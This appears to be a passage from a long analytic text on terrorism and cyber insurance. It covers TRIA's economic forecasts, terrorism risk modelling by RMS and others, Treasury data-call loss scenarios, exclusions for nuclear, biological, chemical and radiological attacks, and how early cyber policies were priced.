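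By 2008, even without another attack, they expected GDP to be $53 billion (0.4%) lower, household wealth $512 billion lower, and employment 326,000 lower. The main steps were:

1. Without the Act, businesses pay $8.2 billion a year more for terrorism insurance on their buildings.
2. Spread over $8.2 trillion of commercial and other non-residential structures, this adds 0.1 percentage points to an annual cost of capital of 8.8%.
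3. Businesses eventually want about $107 billion less of such property, and they close a fifth of the gap each year, which cuts investment by $18 billion in the first year.
4. Property owners are poorer and spend less. Workers' compensation premiums also rise, which makes labour slightly more expensive.

Congress renewed the Act in 2005, so nobody could check the forecast. Much depends on the $8.2 billion increase in premiums that Hubbard and Deal expected. Terrorism premiums have averaged a little over $3 billion a year since 2003, so the expected increase alone was more than twice what businesses have typically paid in total. Prices in 2002 were high enough to make that conceivable, but at such prices many businesses would have gone without cover. Hubbard and Deal acknowledge that the forecast might overstate the long-run losses because it ignores any help from lower interest rates, but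 they note that it also leaves out the short-term disruption when businesses can't buy cover at all.

Hubbard and Deal also argue, without relying on this model, that another attack like September 11 could cause thousands of additional bankruptcies and tens of thousands more job losses if the Act weren't in place. The September 11 attacks destroyed, damaged or seriously disrupted an estimated 14,632 businesses, most of them small, and insurance money helped many to reopen. Brown and colleagues point out that investors who own small stakes in many buildings are already protected against losing any one of them. The owner of a single restaurant has no such protection, and in 2002 many owners weren't insured against that loss.

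## Modelling attackers who choose their targets

After Hurricane Andrew, private insurers kept covering storms in Florida, helped by firms such as Applied Insurance Research (AIR) and Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which built computer models of hurricane and earthquake losses. Brown and colleagues thought similar models might be feasible for terrorism, and the modelling firms were already working on them by the time the paper appeared in 2004.

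Terrorism was harder to model than hurricanes because terrorists look for weak targets. The actuary John Major, of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, pointed out in Insurance Journal (2002) that terrorists respond to defences by changing their targets and methods, whereas a storm doesn't change course after someone builds a seawall. In *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, he proposed borrowing from game theory, the mathematics of opponents who anticipate each other's moves.

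Terrorists also copy methods that have worked for others, so one successful attack can make old estimates obsolete. Governments change the likelihood of an attack by tightening security or arresting plotters, and they keep much of what they know secret.

### Security that moves an attack elsewhere

Suppose terrorists can attack one of two buildings and will choose the one where they expect to do more damage:

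| | Damage if the attack succeeds | Chance of success | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building A | $2 billion | 50% | $1 billion |
| Building A with new barriers | $2 billion | 40% | $0.8 billion |
| Building B | $1.2 billion | 70% | $0.84 billion |

The attackers choose A until its owner installs the barriers, and then they switch to B. Expected damage per attack falls from $1 billion to $0.84 billion, but B's owner now bears all of it.

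The barriers save A's owner $1 billion per attack but save the two owners together only $160 million. If an attack were certain and the barriers cost $500 million, A's owner would buy them, and the two owners together would lose $340 million. A smaller improvement that cut the chance of success at A to 45% would leave A as the better target, so the two owners together would gain the full $100 million reduction in expected damage.

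This complicates pricing because the right premium for B depends on security at a building that B's insurer may know nothing about. An insurer that covered both buildings would value the barriers at $160 million, their combined value to the two owners. Pool Re, which has about 90% of Britain's terrorism property market, is close to being such an insurer.

There is some evidence that terrorists switch targets. After al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, the United States spent several hundred million dollars protecting or moving its embassies. *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (Woo, 2005) reports that terrorists later scouted the American mission in Istanbul but made no plan to attack it because its security was too good. In November 2003 they bombed the British consulate and the local headquarters of the British bank HSBC instead. President Bush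 was visiting Britain at the time, which may have given them another reason to choose British targets.

Gordon Woo, the mathematician who designed RMS's terrorism model, expected attacks to shift towards public transport as commercial buildings improved their security. This shift would reduce insurers' losses, provided insurers required high security standards at the properties they covered, but it might leave train passengers worse off.

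### Security that protects the neighbours

Other precautions make everyone safer. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, use the example of airlines that screen checked bags. A bomb can reach a plane in a bag the airline accepted itself or in one transferred from another airline.

Imagine two airlines that don't rescreen transferred bags. A destroyed plane costs $1 billion, and screening costs each airline $95 million. If an airline doesn't screen, there is a 10% chance that a bomb in one of its bags destroys its own plane and a separate 10% chance that one destroys the other airline's plane. (These odds are absurdly high, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

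If the other airline screens, an airline that starts screening avoids a 10% chance of losing $1 billion. This saves $100 million on average, which is more than screening costs, so it should screen. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is a 10% chance that a transferred bag would destroy the plane anyway, so screening saves only $90 million on average, which is less than it costs.

The airlines can therefore settle into either of two stable outcomes. If both screen, each pays $95 million. If neither does, each faces an expected loss of $190 million, but neither would gain by screening alone. Kunreuther and Heal find the same two outcomes for a wide range of costs and risks. The problem can get worse as the number of firms grows. With twenty unscreened partners, each posing the same 10% risk, screening would reduce an airline's expected loss by only about $12 million.

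They conclude that insurance and legal liability won't necessarily produce enough security, and that getting firms to invest takes regulation, taxes or coordination through an industry association. Persuading only some of the firms may be enough, though. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, work out the smallest group whose investment would lead all the others to follow, which in their example is a single airline.

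Owners spend too much on barriers that divert attacks and too little on screening that protects others. Cheap government-backed insurance weakens their reason to spend on either, which does harm in the airline example but could reduce waste in the example of the two buildings. The objection that free federal reinsurance discourages security is therefore weaker for concrete barriers around a single tower than for measures that help catch a bomb or a plotter.

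### How the RMS model works

RMS launched its U.S. terrorism model in September 2002. According to Insurance Journal (2002), it covered about 1,500 targets and 16 kinds of attack on each. RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, from about a decade later, describes more than 90,000 simulated attacks on 9,800 targets around the world. They covered 35 kinds of attack, including 600-pound car bombs and ten-ton truck bombs.

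To choose among so many targets, Woo, in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, starts with the judgement of terrorism experts. They sort cities into tiers, and kinds of target such as skyscrapers and bridges into classes, according to how attractive each would be to al-Qaeda. Woo assumes that attractiveness falls by a constant proportion with each step down a ranking. He then allows for the likelihood that the most attractive targets are also the best defended, and arrives at this formula:

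log(probability of choosing a target) = a − b₁ × city tier − b₂ × target class

The numbers b₁ and b₂ control how quickly the probability falls. If the probability halves with each step down the city ranking, a skyscraper in a third-tier city is a quarter as likely to be the target as one in a first-tier city.

Woo likens the formula to the Gutenberg–Richter relation, which describes how earthquakes become rarer as their magnitude rises, but seismologists can check that relation against thousands of recorded earthquakes. Woo's assumption about constant proportions comes from Fechner's law, a psychological rule about how people perceive stimuli, and this is a weak basis for a claim about terrorists' preferences. Where data are sparse, b₁ and b₂ also depend on expert judgement.

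Modellers collect such judgements through expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' opinions into probabilities. RMS consulted senior American officials, and its advisers included people from the research organisation RAND, the defence publisher Jane's and the University of St Andrews.

The model then has to estimate how likely a plot is to succeed. RMS assumes that the authorities are more likely to discover a larger plot, because each plotter has friends and relatives who might learn of it. If each plotter had an independent 10% chance of giving the plot away, two plotters would escape detection 81% of the time, ten 35% of the time, and nineteen, the number of hijackers on September 11, 14% of the time. Osama bin Laden apparently saw the same problem, since he told followers to use no more than ten people for a plot inside the United States.

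In the RMS model, five urban areas account for about three-quarters of the country's expected terrorism losses, including 41% for New York alone. This is compatible with terrorists preferring soft targets, because big cities have many poorly protected places as well as famous ones.

### Damage is easier to estimate than frequency

Once a modeller has specified the weapon and the place, estimating the damage is largely an engineering problem. Engineers can test explosives, simulate the blast and compare the results with real bombings. In August 2003, for example, a car bomb exploded about 25 metres short of the entrance to the Marriott Hotel in Jakarta. Blast modelling suggests that the damage would have cost about one and a half times as much if the bomb had exploded at the entrance.

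Nobody can test how often terrorists will attack. Four hurricanes hit Florida in 2004, and the government could do nothing to stop the later ones. After a major terrorist attack it can arrest suspects and tighten border controls, which makes a second attack less likely for a while. Woo illustrates this with a simple model in which large attacks succeed only when security is relaxed. Each success puts the country on alert, and the alertness gradually wears off:

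attacks per year = U × V ÷ (U + V)

U is the yearly rate of successful attacks while security is relaxed, and V is the yearly rate at which alertness wears off. If relaxed security allows one attack every two years on average and alertness lasts an average of four years, then U is 0.5 and V is 0.25. The country then suffers an average of one attack every six years. If alertness lasts eight years instead, the country suffers one every ten.

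Estimating U and V is harder than writing the formula, because they depend on the plans of secretive groups and the work of intelligence agencies, and RMS has no access to classified information. Woo accepts that any such calculation includes subjective probabilities. RMS let its clients run the model under several sets of assumptions, which Woo calls "Risk Outlooks", to see how their decisions would fare under each. This is a sensible use of an uncertain model, but an insurer still has to decide which outlook to base its premiums on.

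RMS later became more confident. In court records, it found 30 major plots in the United States that led to terrorism convictions in the decade after September 11. Before the Boston Marathon bombing, it counted only three major plotters whom the authorities had failed to stop, and all three of their bombs failed. Two of the men tried to blow up airliners, with explosives in a shoe in 2001 and in underwear in 2009, and the third left a car bomb in Times Square in 2010. After allowing for near misses like these, RMS found that the record agreed closely with its modelled frequency, which it described as "quite narrowly bounded".

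The count is an improvement on opinion alone, but it can't include undiscovered plots. RMS itself says that many of the plotters were amateurs, so their record may be weak evidence about a patient, well-funded group like the one that carried out the September 11 attacks. RMS was also selling the model, so it had an interest in showing that it worked.

RMS reports that the standard deviation of annual losses is almost six times their average. This ratio measures how much losses vary from year to year, and we can infer little from it about how well anyone knows the odds. For example, an event with a *known* 1 in 37 chance of happening each year and a fixed loss would have a ratio of six.

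### Limits on what one bomb can hit

An insurer that doesn't trust the frequency estimates can limit how much it would lose in a single attack. Woo calls September 11 a costly failure by insurers to monitor how much they covered in one place. When RMS launched its model, its chief executive, Hemant Shah, told clients to start by tracking what they insured at each location, across every kind of policy.

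An analyst places an imaginary bomb on a map, draws circles around it, and adds up what the insurer would owe. The destruction rates below come from the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), a form that insurers fill in. The insured values are made up.

| Distance from the bomb | Insured property | Share destroyed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 metres | $200 million | 100% | $200 million |
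| 100 to 300 metres | $400 million | 50% | $200 million |
| 300 to 500 metres | $800 million | 25% | $200 million |

The insurer would lose $600 million, before counting fires, lost business and injured workers. If it is willing to lose only $500 million, it has to drop some policies, lower coverage limits or buy reinsurance. The analyst then moves the bomb to the next street and repeats the calculation.

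An insurer can limit its accumulation without estimating the probability of an attack. The limit protects it from ruin, but it still needs that probability to set a premium. The limit also restricts cover where buildings stand closest together. An insurer near its limit in Lower Manhattan may turn away a well-guarded tower because it already covers the one next door. A limit based on the damage from a truck bomb also offers little protection against a weapon that contaminates a whole district.

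### The Treasury's annual data call

The U.S. Treasury has collected information each year since 2016 from the insurers in its terrorism programme, and made answers mandatory in 2017 (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI.

Most of the form concerns premiums, policies and reinsurance. Insurers also list the five places where they have the most property and payroll at risk, both in large metropolitan areas and elsewhere. The last part describes an imaginary attack, and insurers estimate what it would cost. The U.S. Treasury's official notice, *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), requires that part from captives, large American insurers, and foreign insurers that sell specialist cover without a state licence. Small insurers skip it, and those with less than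 $10 million of eligible premiums are generally exempt from the whole form.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a fuel-laden cargo jet from Dulles airport on a Tuesday morning and blow it up 70 metres above Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The explosion, equal to 10 tons of TNT, hits eleven data centres and an electricity substation, and 40% of the insured workers within 500 metres die. At the same moment, the group uses malware to shut down a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of the provider's services return after 18 hours, a quarter after 36 hours, a quarter after three days and the rest after a week, so the average service is down for about three days.

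Each insurer estimates its total loss and then works out how much of it would fall on policyholders' deductibles, its own funds, private reinsurers and the federal government. The Federal Insurance Office published the combined results:

| | Property and workers' compensation | Cyber policies | Federal payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign specialist insurers | $0.83 billion | $4.72 billion | $1.50 billion |
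| Captives | $0.04 billion | $4.68 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Large American insurers | $0.72 billion | $3.51 billion | $1.10 billion |
| Total | $1.59 billion | $12.90 billion | $4.85 billion |

The plane and its explosives account for only about a ninth of the loss. Most of the rest comes from businesses across the country that can't operate without the cloud, so limits based on distance from a bomb wouldn't capture these losses. The government would later have to collect about $6.8 billion in surcharges, 140% of what it paid.

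The cyber total probably overstates the insured loss from any single attack of this kind. Each insurer filling in the form must assume that the attack hits whichever large cloud provider would cost that insurer the most. If one insurer picks Amazon and another picks Microsoft, the total combines losses from two different attacks. This is still a sensible way to test each insurer's finances.

The estimates also leave out liability claims, which the Treasury doesn't ask about because insurers can't reasonably predict who would sue whom after an attack. The Treasury tells insurers to assume that exclusions for critical infrastructure failures don't apply, although insurers and policyholders might well argue about those exclusions in court after a real attack.

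### Can anyone check the estimates?

The Treasury can compare the premiums that insurers report with their filings to state regulators, but it has no comparable record for an attack that never happened. Carpenter and colleagues say that it checks the catastrophe estimates against similar ones from the states. That check is limited because, since 2018, insurers have been able to submit mostly the same information to the Treasury and the state regulators through a joint data call.

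The Treasury could learn more by asking insurers about the same attack two years running. It writes a new scenario every year, so when an insurer's estimate changes, it is hard to tell whether the change came from the insurer's policies, its methods or the scenario. The Treasury could also describe a real bombing or cloud outage, have insurers estimate their losses from the policies they had in force at the time, and compare the estimates with the claims they paid.

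Carpenter and colleagues argue that the exercise is valuable even if the numbers are rough, because insurers and officials practise thinking about disasters they haven't seen and may find ways to reduce the harm. This seems right, and the exercise is cheap. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, and the Treasury estimates that a large insurer needs about 90 hours to complete the form. They also say that underwriting leads insurers to give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The data call can't do much of that, because it includes no question about how likely the attack is.

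Frequency is the hardest thing to check. Woo defines "macroterrorism" as an attack causing more than $1 billion of losses or 500 deaths, and the United States has had none since 2001. The probability of 25 such quiet years would be 78% if the true chance of an attack were 1% a year, and 36% if it were 4%. The quiet years are therefore only about twice as likely if the lower estimate is right, although an insurer that believed the higher one would expect four times the losses. Another attack next year wouldn't settle the matter either, because even at 1% a year there is a 23% chance of at least one in 26 years.

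## Nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological terrorism

A nuclear explosion or a cloud of anthrax spores could make buildings across a city unusable, so the distance limits that insurers use for truck bombs are of little help. Insurers therefore treat nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological (NBCR) attacks as a separate class. Most exclude them from property policies, although they now cover ordinary bombs. The usual example of a radiological attack is a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with conventional explosives.

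Past attacks of these kinds have been small. GAO (2008) lists a cult that put salmonella in Oregon salad bars in 1984 and made 751 people ill, a sarin attack that killed 12 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Insurers worry about much larger attacks. In a RAND simulation that GAO also cites, a ten-kiloton nuclear bomb in the port of Long Beach, California, kills 60,000 people at once and causes losses of up to $1 trillion.

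### Contamination, delayed illness and size

Anthrax can keep people out of a building for a long time without damaging its structure. Insurers told GAO (2006) that they couldn't predict how long decontamination would take, or when anyone would be willing to go in and assess the damage. The authorities would probably decide how clean a building had to be only after the attack, so insurers can't work out the cost of cleanup beforehand.

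Illness can take even longer to appear. Someone who breathes in radioactive dust at work may develop cancer years later, and the workers' compensation insurer must pay even if the policy has since expired. The cause may also be hard to establish. If an office worker catches smallpox during an outbreak, the insurer owes nothing unless the infection happened at work.

The possible size of the loss is probably the main reason insurers are reluctant to cover NBCR terrorism. Most of the academics GAO interviewed in 2006 thought the potential for catastrophic losses deterred insurers more than the lack of data did. Several pointed to Florida, which insurers were leaving even though they knew far more about hurricanes than about terrorism. An analyst at a rating agency said that if his firm counted NBCR exposure, it might have to downgrade commercial property insurers.

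### Losses beyond the industry's capital

These estimates are all for attacks on New York. The modelling firm AIR produced some for the American Academy of Actuaries (2006), and RMS produced the others, which GAO published in 2008.

| Attack | Estimated loss | Modelling firm |
|---|---|---|
| Truck bomb | $12 billion | AIR |
| 1,000 kg of sarin | $34 billion | RMS |
| Dirty bomb with caesium-137 | $43 billion | RMS |
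| 1 kg of anthrax | $118 billion | RMS |
| Sabotage of a nearby nuclear power plant | $217 billion | RMS |
| "Medium" NBCR attack | $447 billion | AIR |
| 75 kg of anthrax | $501 billion | RMS |
| Five-kiloton nuclear bomb | $584 billion | RMS |
| "Large" NBCR attack | $778 billion | AIR |

AIR's figures include group life insurance, which RMS left out. All the figures assume that the attack succeeds, so they are not evidence of how likely such an attack is.

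The largest estimate includes about $484 billion of workers' compensation claims, $82 billion of group life claims and $158 billion of commercial property claims. Insurers can exclude NBCR attacks from property policies, but generally not from workers' compensation or group life, so they would still face $566 billion of claims even if every property exclusion held up. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of $414 billion in September 2005.

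PropertyCasualty360's *TRIA Analysis Sparks Feud* (2006) reports that J. Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation of America criticized an earlier analysis by the same group of Academy actuaries. He complained that the group's members had ties to the insurance industry, and that the analysis ignored a 35% tax write-off and didn't properly discuss how improbable such attacks were.

The Academy's 2006 letter shows that tax write-offs would give insurers limited help after an attack. At a 35% tax rate, writing off $696 billion of property and casualty losses would be worth $244 billion, but the industry had paid only about $15 billion of tax in 2004. Insurers could reclaim tax from just the two previous years, so they could save perhaps $45 billion soon after the attack, and those that went bankrupt could never use the rest.

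Hunter's point about probability is fair, but it doesn't make the risk much easier to insure. The Academy describes the worst events as hundreds of times larger than the average annual loss in the models. If a $696 billion loss is 300 times the average, the average is about $2.3 billion a year, which American businesses could easily afford. But holding $696 billion of capital, which is more than insurers have, would cost about $56 billion a year at the 8% return assumed in earlier examples.

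The federal programme wouldn't cover the shortfall either, because its annual cap is $100 billion. In the Academy's largest scenario, workers' compensation claims alone would be nearly five times that amount. The Federal Insurance Office still warns of this problem and cites RMS loss estimates of up to $625 billion. Carpenter and colleagues mention a scenario from the Treasury's programme in which terrorists attack nuclear power plants and release a large amount of radioactive material. Total losses exceed $240 billion, though standard property policies would exclude much of the damage.

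### A dirty bomb in Manhattan

For decades, insurers have excluded nuclear risks from standard property policies, usually with wording that removes cover for "nuclear reaction or radiation, or radioactive contamination, however caused". They had accidents at power stations in mind, and regulators accepted the exclusion because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 had set up a separate liability system for such accidents.

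Suppose a dirty bomb explodes outside a Manhattan office building, the Treasury certifies it as terrorism, and all the businesses nearby have terrorism cover with the standard exclusion. The claims would probably turn out like this:

| Loss | Would an insurer pay? |
|---|---|
| Windows and walls that the blast destroyed | Probably, though the insurer may argue that contamination had already made the building worthless |
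| Fire next to the bomb | Yes, because New York requires fire cover whatever the cause |
| Cleaning radioactive dust from undamaged offices nearby | No |
| Income those offices lose while they are contaminated | No |
| Workers' injuries and later cancers | Yes, through workers' compensation |

The attacks in the third and fourth rows could easily cause the largest property losses, since the dust would travel much further than the blast. Insurers would also have a second reason to refuse these claims if the policy had a pollution exclusion, which they wrote for substances such as asbestos and pesticides.

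If the attackers used sarin or anthrax instead, the nuclear exclusion wouldn't apply, and the insurer would have to rely on the pollution exclusion, which is a weaker defence. Courts in different states disagree about what counts as a pollutant, and an official at New York's insurance department told GAO that the department did not think the term covered chemical or biological terrorism. Some insurers may therefore be covering attacks they believe they have excluded.

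After September 2001, the Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafted exclusions that named the release of biological and chemical materials in a terrorist attack. But the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act doesn't let insurers add special terrorism exclusions to the cover they must offer, so they went back to their older exclusions, which were vaguer.

### What the Act requires

If a policy covers NBCR losses and the Treasury certifies the attack, the government shares the cost as it would for a truck bomb. But the Act lets insurers keep their general exclusions, so a policy that excludes radioactive contamination after an accident can also exclude it after an attack.

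The main exception is workers' compensation, which must cover injuries at work whatever their cause. State fire laws are a smaller exception. Insurers lobbied to weaken them, and by 2006 twelve states had exempted fires caused by terrorism, while sixteen still required insurers to cover them.

It may also be hard to tell whether an outbreak or a leak was terrorism. In 2006, five years after the anthrax letters, GAO noted that nobody had identified the sender. At the time, the Act covered only attacks on behalf of foreign interests, so the Treasury would have struggled to certify the letters as terrorism.

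### Who could get cover

For its 2008 study, GAO interviewed more than 100 insurers, brokers, property owners, regulators and others. Most of the property insurers excluded NBCR attacks. One Washington developer received a quote for NBCR cover that was five times its entire property insurance bill. A Bermuda reinsurer's contract covered only the initial "force or violence" of an attack, not later illness or lost business.

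GAO cites a survey of corporate risk managers in which fewer than 15% had NBCR cover, although only about a tenth of the companies surveyed replied. Seven of the 39 policyholders that GAO contacted insured themselves against NBCR attacks through captives.

Lenders didn't require NBCR cover because borrowers couldn't get it. In 2002 some lenders refused to finance prominent buildings without terrorism insurance, but they seem to have accepted the lack of NBCR cover as normal. That lack has probably prevented very little construction, though it would slow rebuilding after an attack.

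Workers' compensation insurers had to provide the cover but had trouble charging for it. In 2008 the usual surcharge for all terrorism averaged one cent per $100 of payroll, or $1,000 a year for a firm with a $10 million payroll. The rate was generally the same across a state, so an employer in a skyscraper paid the same as one in a small town. The association of state regulators replied to GAO that workers' compensation was profitable, but a few profitable years without an attack don't show that the surcharge is high enough. In 2025 insurers earned about $1.1 billion from terrorism charges on these policies. At that rate they would need some 450 years to collect $484 billion.

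The market has grown a little since GAO's studies. The Federal Insurance Office reports that most groups of insurers have recently increased the share of their policy limits that include at least some NBCR cover, and the broker Marsh reports that several insurers now sell it separately. But NBCR reinsurance remains scarce, and much of the property reinsurance that exists supports captives. The Office also suspects that cover is much rarer in big cities than nationally.

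### How Britain covers these attacks

Pool Re includes NBCR damage in its ordinary terrorism cover. If the dirty bomb exploded in the City of London, a property owner with that cover could claim for contamination as well as broken windows. The owner's insurer would have a smaller deductible than after a conventional bombing. The Treasury's loan has no upper limit, so an insurer can sell the cover without knowing how bad the worst attack could be.

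Two researchers told GAO that the price of terrorism cover doubled when Pool Re added NBCR attacks after September 2001. Most small British firms decline terrorism cover, so they get no NBCR cover from the scheme. Pool Re has an easier job than an American scheme would, because it reinsures property policies but not workers' compensation, which makes up more than 60% of the Academy's largest estimate.

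### Attempts to require the cover in America

In 2005 and again in 2007, Congress considered making insurers offer NBCR cover, and in 2007 the House passed a bill that would have required it. The bill would have given insurers much better terms for these attacks than for conventional ones. The deductible would have started at 3.5% of eligible premiums instead of 20%, and the federal share of losses above it would have risen from 85% for smaller attacks to 95% for the largest.

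An insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums and $700 million of claims would have borne $275 million after a conventional attack under the 2007 rules. Under the House bill, it would have borne about $135 million after a fairly small NBCR attack ($35 million plus 15% of the remaining $665 million).

RAND's research suggests that these better terms were essential. *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007) compared the existing Act with letting it expire and with adding an NBCR requirement but changing nothing else. It found that the requirement would do little to increase NBCR cover and could reduce conventional cover. Dixon explains in PropertyCasualty360's *RAND Study to Back TRIA Extension* (2007) that insurers would raise their premiums to pay for the extra risk, and some customers would then drop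 terrorism cover altogether.

That result depends on selling the two kinds of cover together. The House bill would have let insurers offer them separately to customers who turned down the combined policy. RAND didn't model this option but doubted that it would increase NBCR sales much, because demand seemed low. It might still have protected sales of conventional cover.

RAND's final study was more favourable to a requirement. Claims Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007) reports that a requirement could work better if Congress lowered the deductible and gave insurers firmer assurance that they would owe nothing above the $100 billion cap. GAO adds that such a programme might save taxpayers money on average. More businesses would be insured against smaller, more likely attacks, so the government would face less pressure to compensate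 them, but it could pay more after an extremely large attack. The saving also depends on whether the government would otherwise compensate many uninsured businesses, which is plausible but not certain.

In December 2007 Congress made the cap firmer but dropped the NBCR requirement, and asked GAO to study the subject again. The objections GAO heard the following year probably help explain why Congress dropped the requirement. Some in the industry warned that insurers would leave the commercial property market, or avoid risky cities, if they had to offer the cover. Small insurers might not be able to afford even their reduced share of a loss. Others expected premiums so high that few businesses would buy the cover. In a trade article, Macdonald (2010) wrote that many people considered the lack of affordable NBCR cover the Act's greatest failing.

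GAO's interviewees also suggested that the government insure these attacks itself, charge premiums, and pay insurers to handle the claims. This would avoid the shortage of private capital, but the government can't estimate the odds much better than insurers can. Its flood insurance programme charged too little and owed the Treasury more than $17 billion by the end of 2007. Some insurers didn't want to handle the claims either, because they had no experience sending staff into contaminated areas.

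A third possibility was to limit the federal backstop to NBCR attacks and leave conventional ones to private insurers. Insurance Journal's *Insurers Reject Notion of TRIA Renewal for Nuclear-Biological Terrorism Risk Only* (2006) reports that the industry quickly opposed this. Insurers had an interest in keeping federal support for both, and private reinsurance for terrorism was still scarce in 2006. The idea looks better now that reinsurers compete to cover conventional attacks, although some of them do so only because the government covers most of the largest losses.

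## Early cyber policies and the silent-cyber problem, 1997 to 2020

In 1997 the American insurer AIG began underwriting Internet Security Liability, a policy for firms that did business online. Steve Haase, who led its development, had almost no claims data. Premiums started at $2,500 a year, according to getAbstract, which publishes book summaries.

Banks could already insure against computer fraud, but nobody knew what would go wrong for an ordinary company with a website. Woods and Wolff (2024) describe three early guesses in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*. Leib Dodell at the insurer Chubb expected companies to face lawsuits over what they published online. Ty Sagalow at AIG wanted to cover the income a firm loses when attackers knock its website offline by flooding it with traffic. Emily Freeman and colleagues at the broker Marsh designed a policy for downtime from hacking, fraud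 and viruses, with some liability and privacy cover.

To price its policy, Sagalow's team assumed that a customer would prove its lost income after a cyberattack as it would after a fire. The team then asked companies' technology chiefs how long attacks would last and how often they would happen compared with fires. Sagalow later said that "of course it was a complete guess".

The guess was profitable for AIG, which reportedly sold $100 million of cover around the turn of the century at a loss ratio of 11%. That low ratio is weak evidence that the price was high enough, since Sasria's was also low, at 13%, in the year before the South African riots. AIG and its rivals reduced their risk by selling few policies, with low limits.

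Some insurers also inspected their customers carefully. Hiscox assessed the security of each applicant and of its internet service provider. AIG gave a 25% discount to firms that the National Computer Security Association had certified. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping customers prevent losses.

### How breach laws created demand

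Large-scale demand came from the cost of responding to data theft, a loss that none of the three designers had put first. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data, and by 2007 more than half of the American states had similar laws. A company that might once have kept a theft quiet now had to write to its customers, often paid to monitor their credit records, and could expect a class action lawsuit.

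Thieves stole 45.6 million payment card numbers from the retailer TJX in 2006 and more than 100 million from Heartland Payment Systems in 2008. Large firms bought the most insurance because they held the most card records and feared lawsuits most. Many wanted at least $50 million of cover. Few insurers would sell that much on their own, so several insurers each took a layer of the loss.

The retailer Target had assembled $100 million of cover this way before its 2013 breach. It had sought more, but some insurers refused. In 2014, the most cover a business could usually buy fell from $300–350 million to about $250 million. Insurers reacted to a large loss much as reinsurers had after September 2001, though far more mildly.

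### Setting prices without claims

American insurers that sell licensed policies must file their wording and prices with state regulators, and many of these filings are public. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, examined 235 of them from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. In 56 filings the insurer explained where its prices came from, usually after admitting that it had little or no reliable data. The explanations were of five kinds:

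- **Outside figures.** One insurer based its estimate of how often attacks happen partly on a 2011 crime survey, and its estimate of how severe they are partly on a 2003 business school journal.
- **Guesses.** Another set deductibles at "what we believe to be an appropriate level".
- **Competitors' prices.** Several insurers analysed their rivals' rates and adjusted them by judgement.
- **Underwriters' experience.** One filing cited more than 40 years of it, added up across the whole team.
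- **Other kinds of insurance.** One insurer estimated how cyber losses would grow from ten years of claims against people who manage money for others.

People in the industry told Romanosky and colleagues that copying a competitor is normal and appropriate. Copying makes sense for a newcomer, but it also meant that similar prices across the market were weak evidence that anyone had measured the risk, because insurers that copied a competitor's price also copied any mistake in it.

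Regulators approved prices without insisting on better data. In one case the state told the insurer to keep separate loss statistics for cyber and review its rates every year. This is a reasonable way to start a market, provided the insurer can gather those statistics before the worst loss occurs.

### A premium from a filed schedule

Nineteen of the 69 pricing schedules in the study charged a flat rate, though four of those also sorted customers into hazard groups. The study's slides, Romanosky and colleagues' *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, include a flat-rate calculation aimed at small businesses:

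| | Computer attack | Network liability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim in a year | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| Average claim | $49,800 | $86,100 |
| Expected loss | $99.60 | $147.23 |
| Share of the premium added for profit | 35% | 35% |
| Premium | $153 | $227 |

The 35% is a share of the final premium, so the insurer divides the expected loss by 65%:

$99.60 ÷ 0.65 = $153

The expected loss for network liability is slightly higher than the printed figures imply, probably because of rounding. A dentist who backs up every file nightly pays the same as one who never does.

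The calculation also leaves out accumulation. Suppose 10,000 firms buy the computer attack cover. The insurer collects $1.53 million a year and expects 20 claims, costing about $1 million. If one virus hits a tenth of those firms, the insurer owes $49.8 million, or more than 32 years of premiums. It could buy reinsurance or hold more capital, but the cost of either would have to come out of the 35%.

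The other 50 schedules began with a base rate, usually for a firm of a given size, and multiplied it by factors for things like the industry and the amount of cover. Take a hospital with $200 million of assets that wants $10 million of cover. In the slides, the base rate for its size is $7,000, the factor for a $10 million limit is 4.786, and the factor for healthcare is 1.20:

$7,000 × 4.786 × 1.20 = $40,202

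Thirty-nine schedules then adjusted the price based on the applicant's answers about security. One schedule multiplied the price by 0.80 to 0.90 for an applicant that had a written security policy and reviewed it every year, and by 1.10 to 1.20 for an applicant that did neither. The hospital would pay roughly $32,000 to $36,000 in the first case and $44,000 to $48,000 in the second. These tables may come from different insurers' filings, so the totals only illustrate the method.

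The limit factor may have been the riskiest part of the formula. With it, $10 million of cover costs less than five times as much as $1 million, which is fair only if very large losses are rare. At least one insurer took its limit factors from professional liability insurance. If very large losses make up a larger share of cyber claims than of professional liability claims, customers who buy the most cover pay too little.

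The security questions were fairly superficial. Insurers asked a lot about what data a firm held and little about how its computer systems were set up, and they usually asked whether it had a security policy but not what the policy said. Only one of the 34 questionnaires included a question about the security budget. Woods and Wolff add that, as more insurers entered the market, customers chose those with the shortest forms and the fewest demands. The careful inspections of the late 1990s mostly disappeared. Yet the business stayed profitable, with a median loss ratio of 35% in 2018, compared with 62% for American property and casualty insurance overall.

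### Losses under policies that never mentioned cyber

While some insurers were learning to sell cyber cover, others were providing it without charging for it, because their ordinary property and liability policies often neither mentioned cyberattacks nor excluded them. The industry calls the possible cover under such policies "silent cyber".

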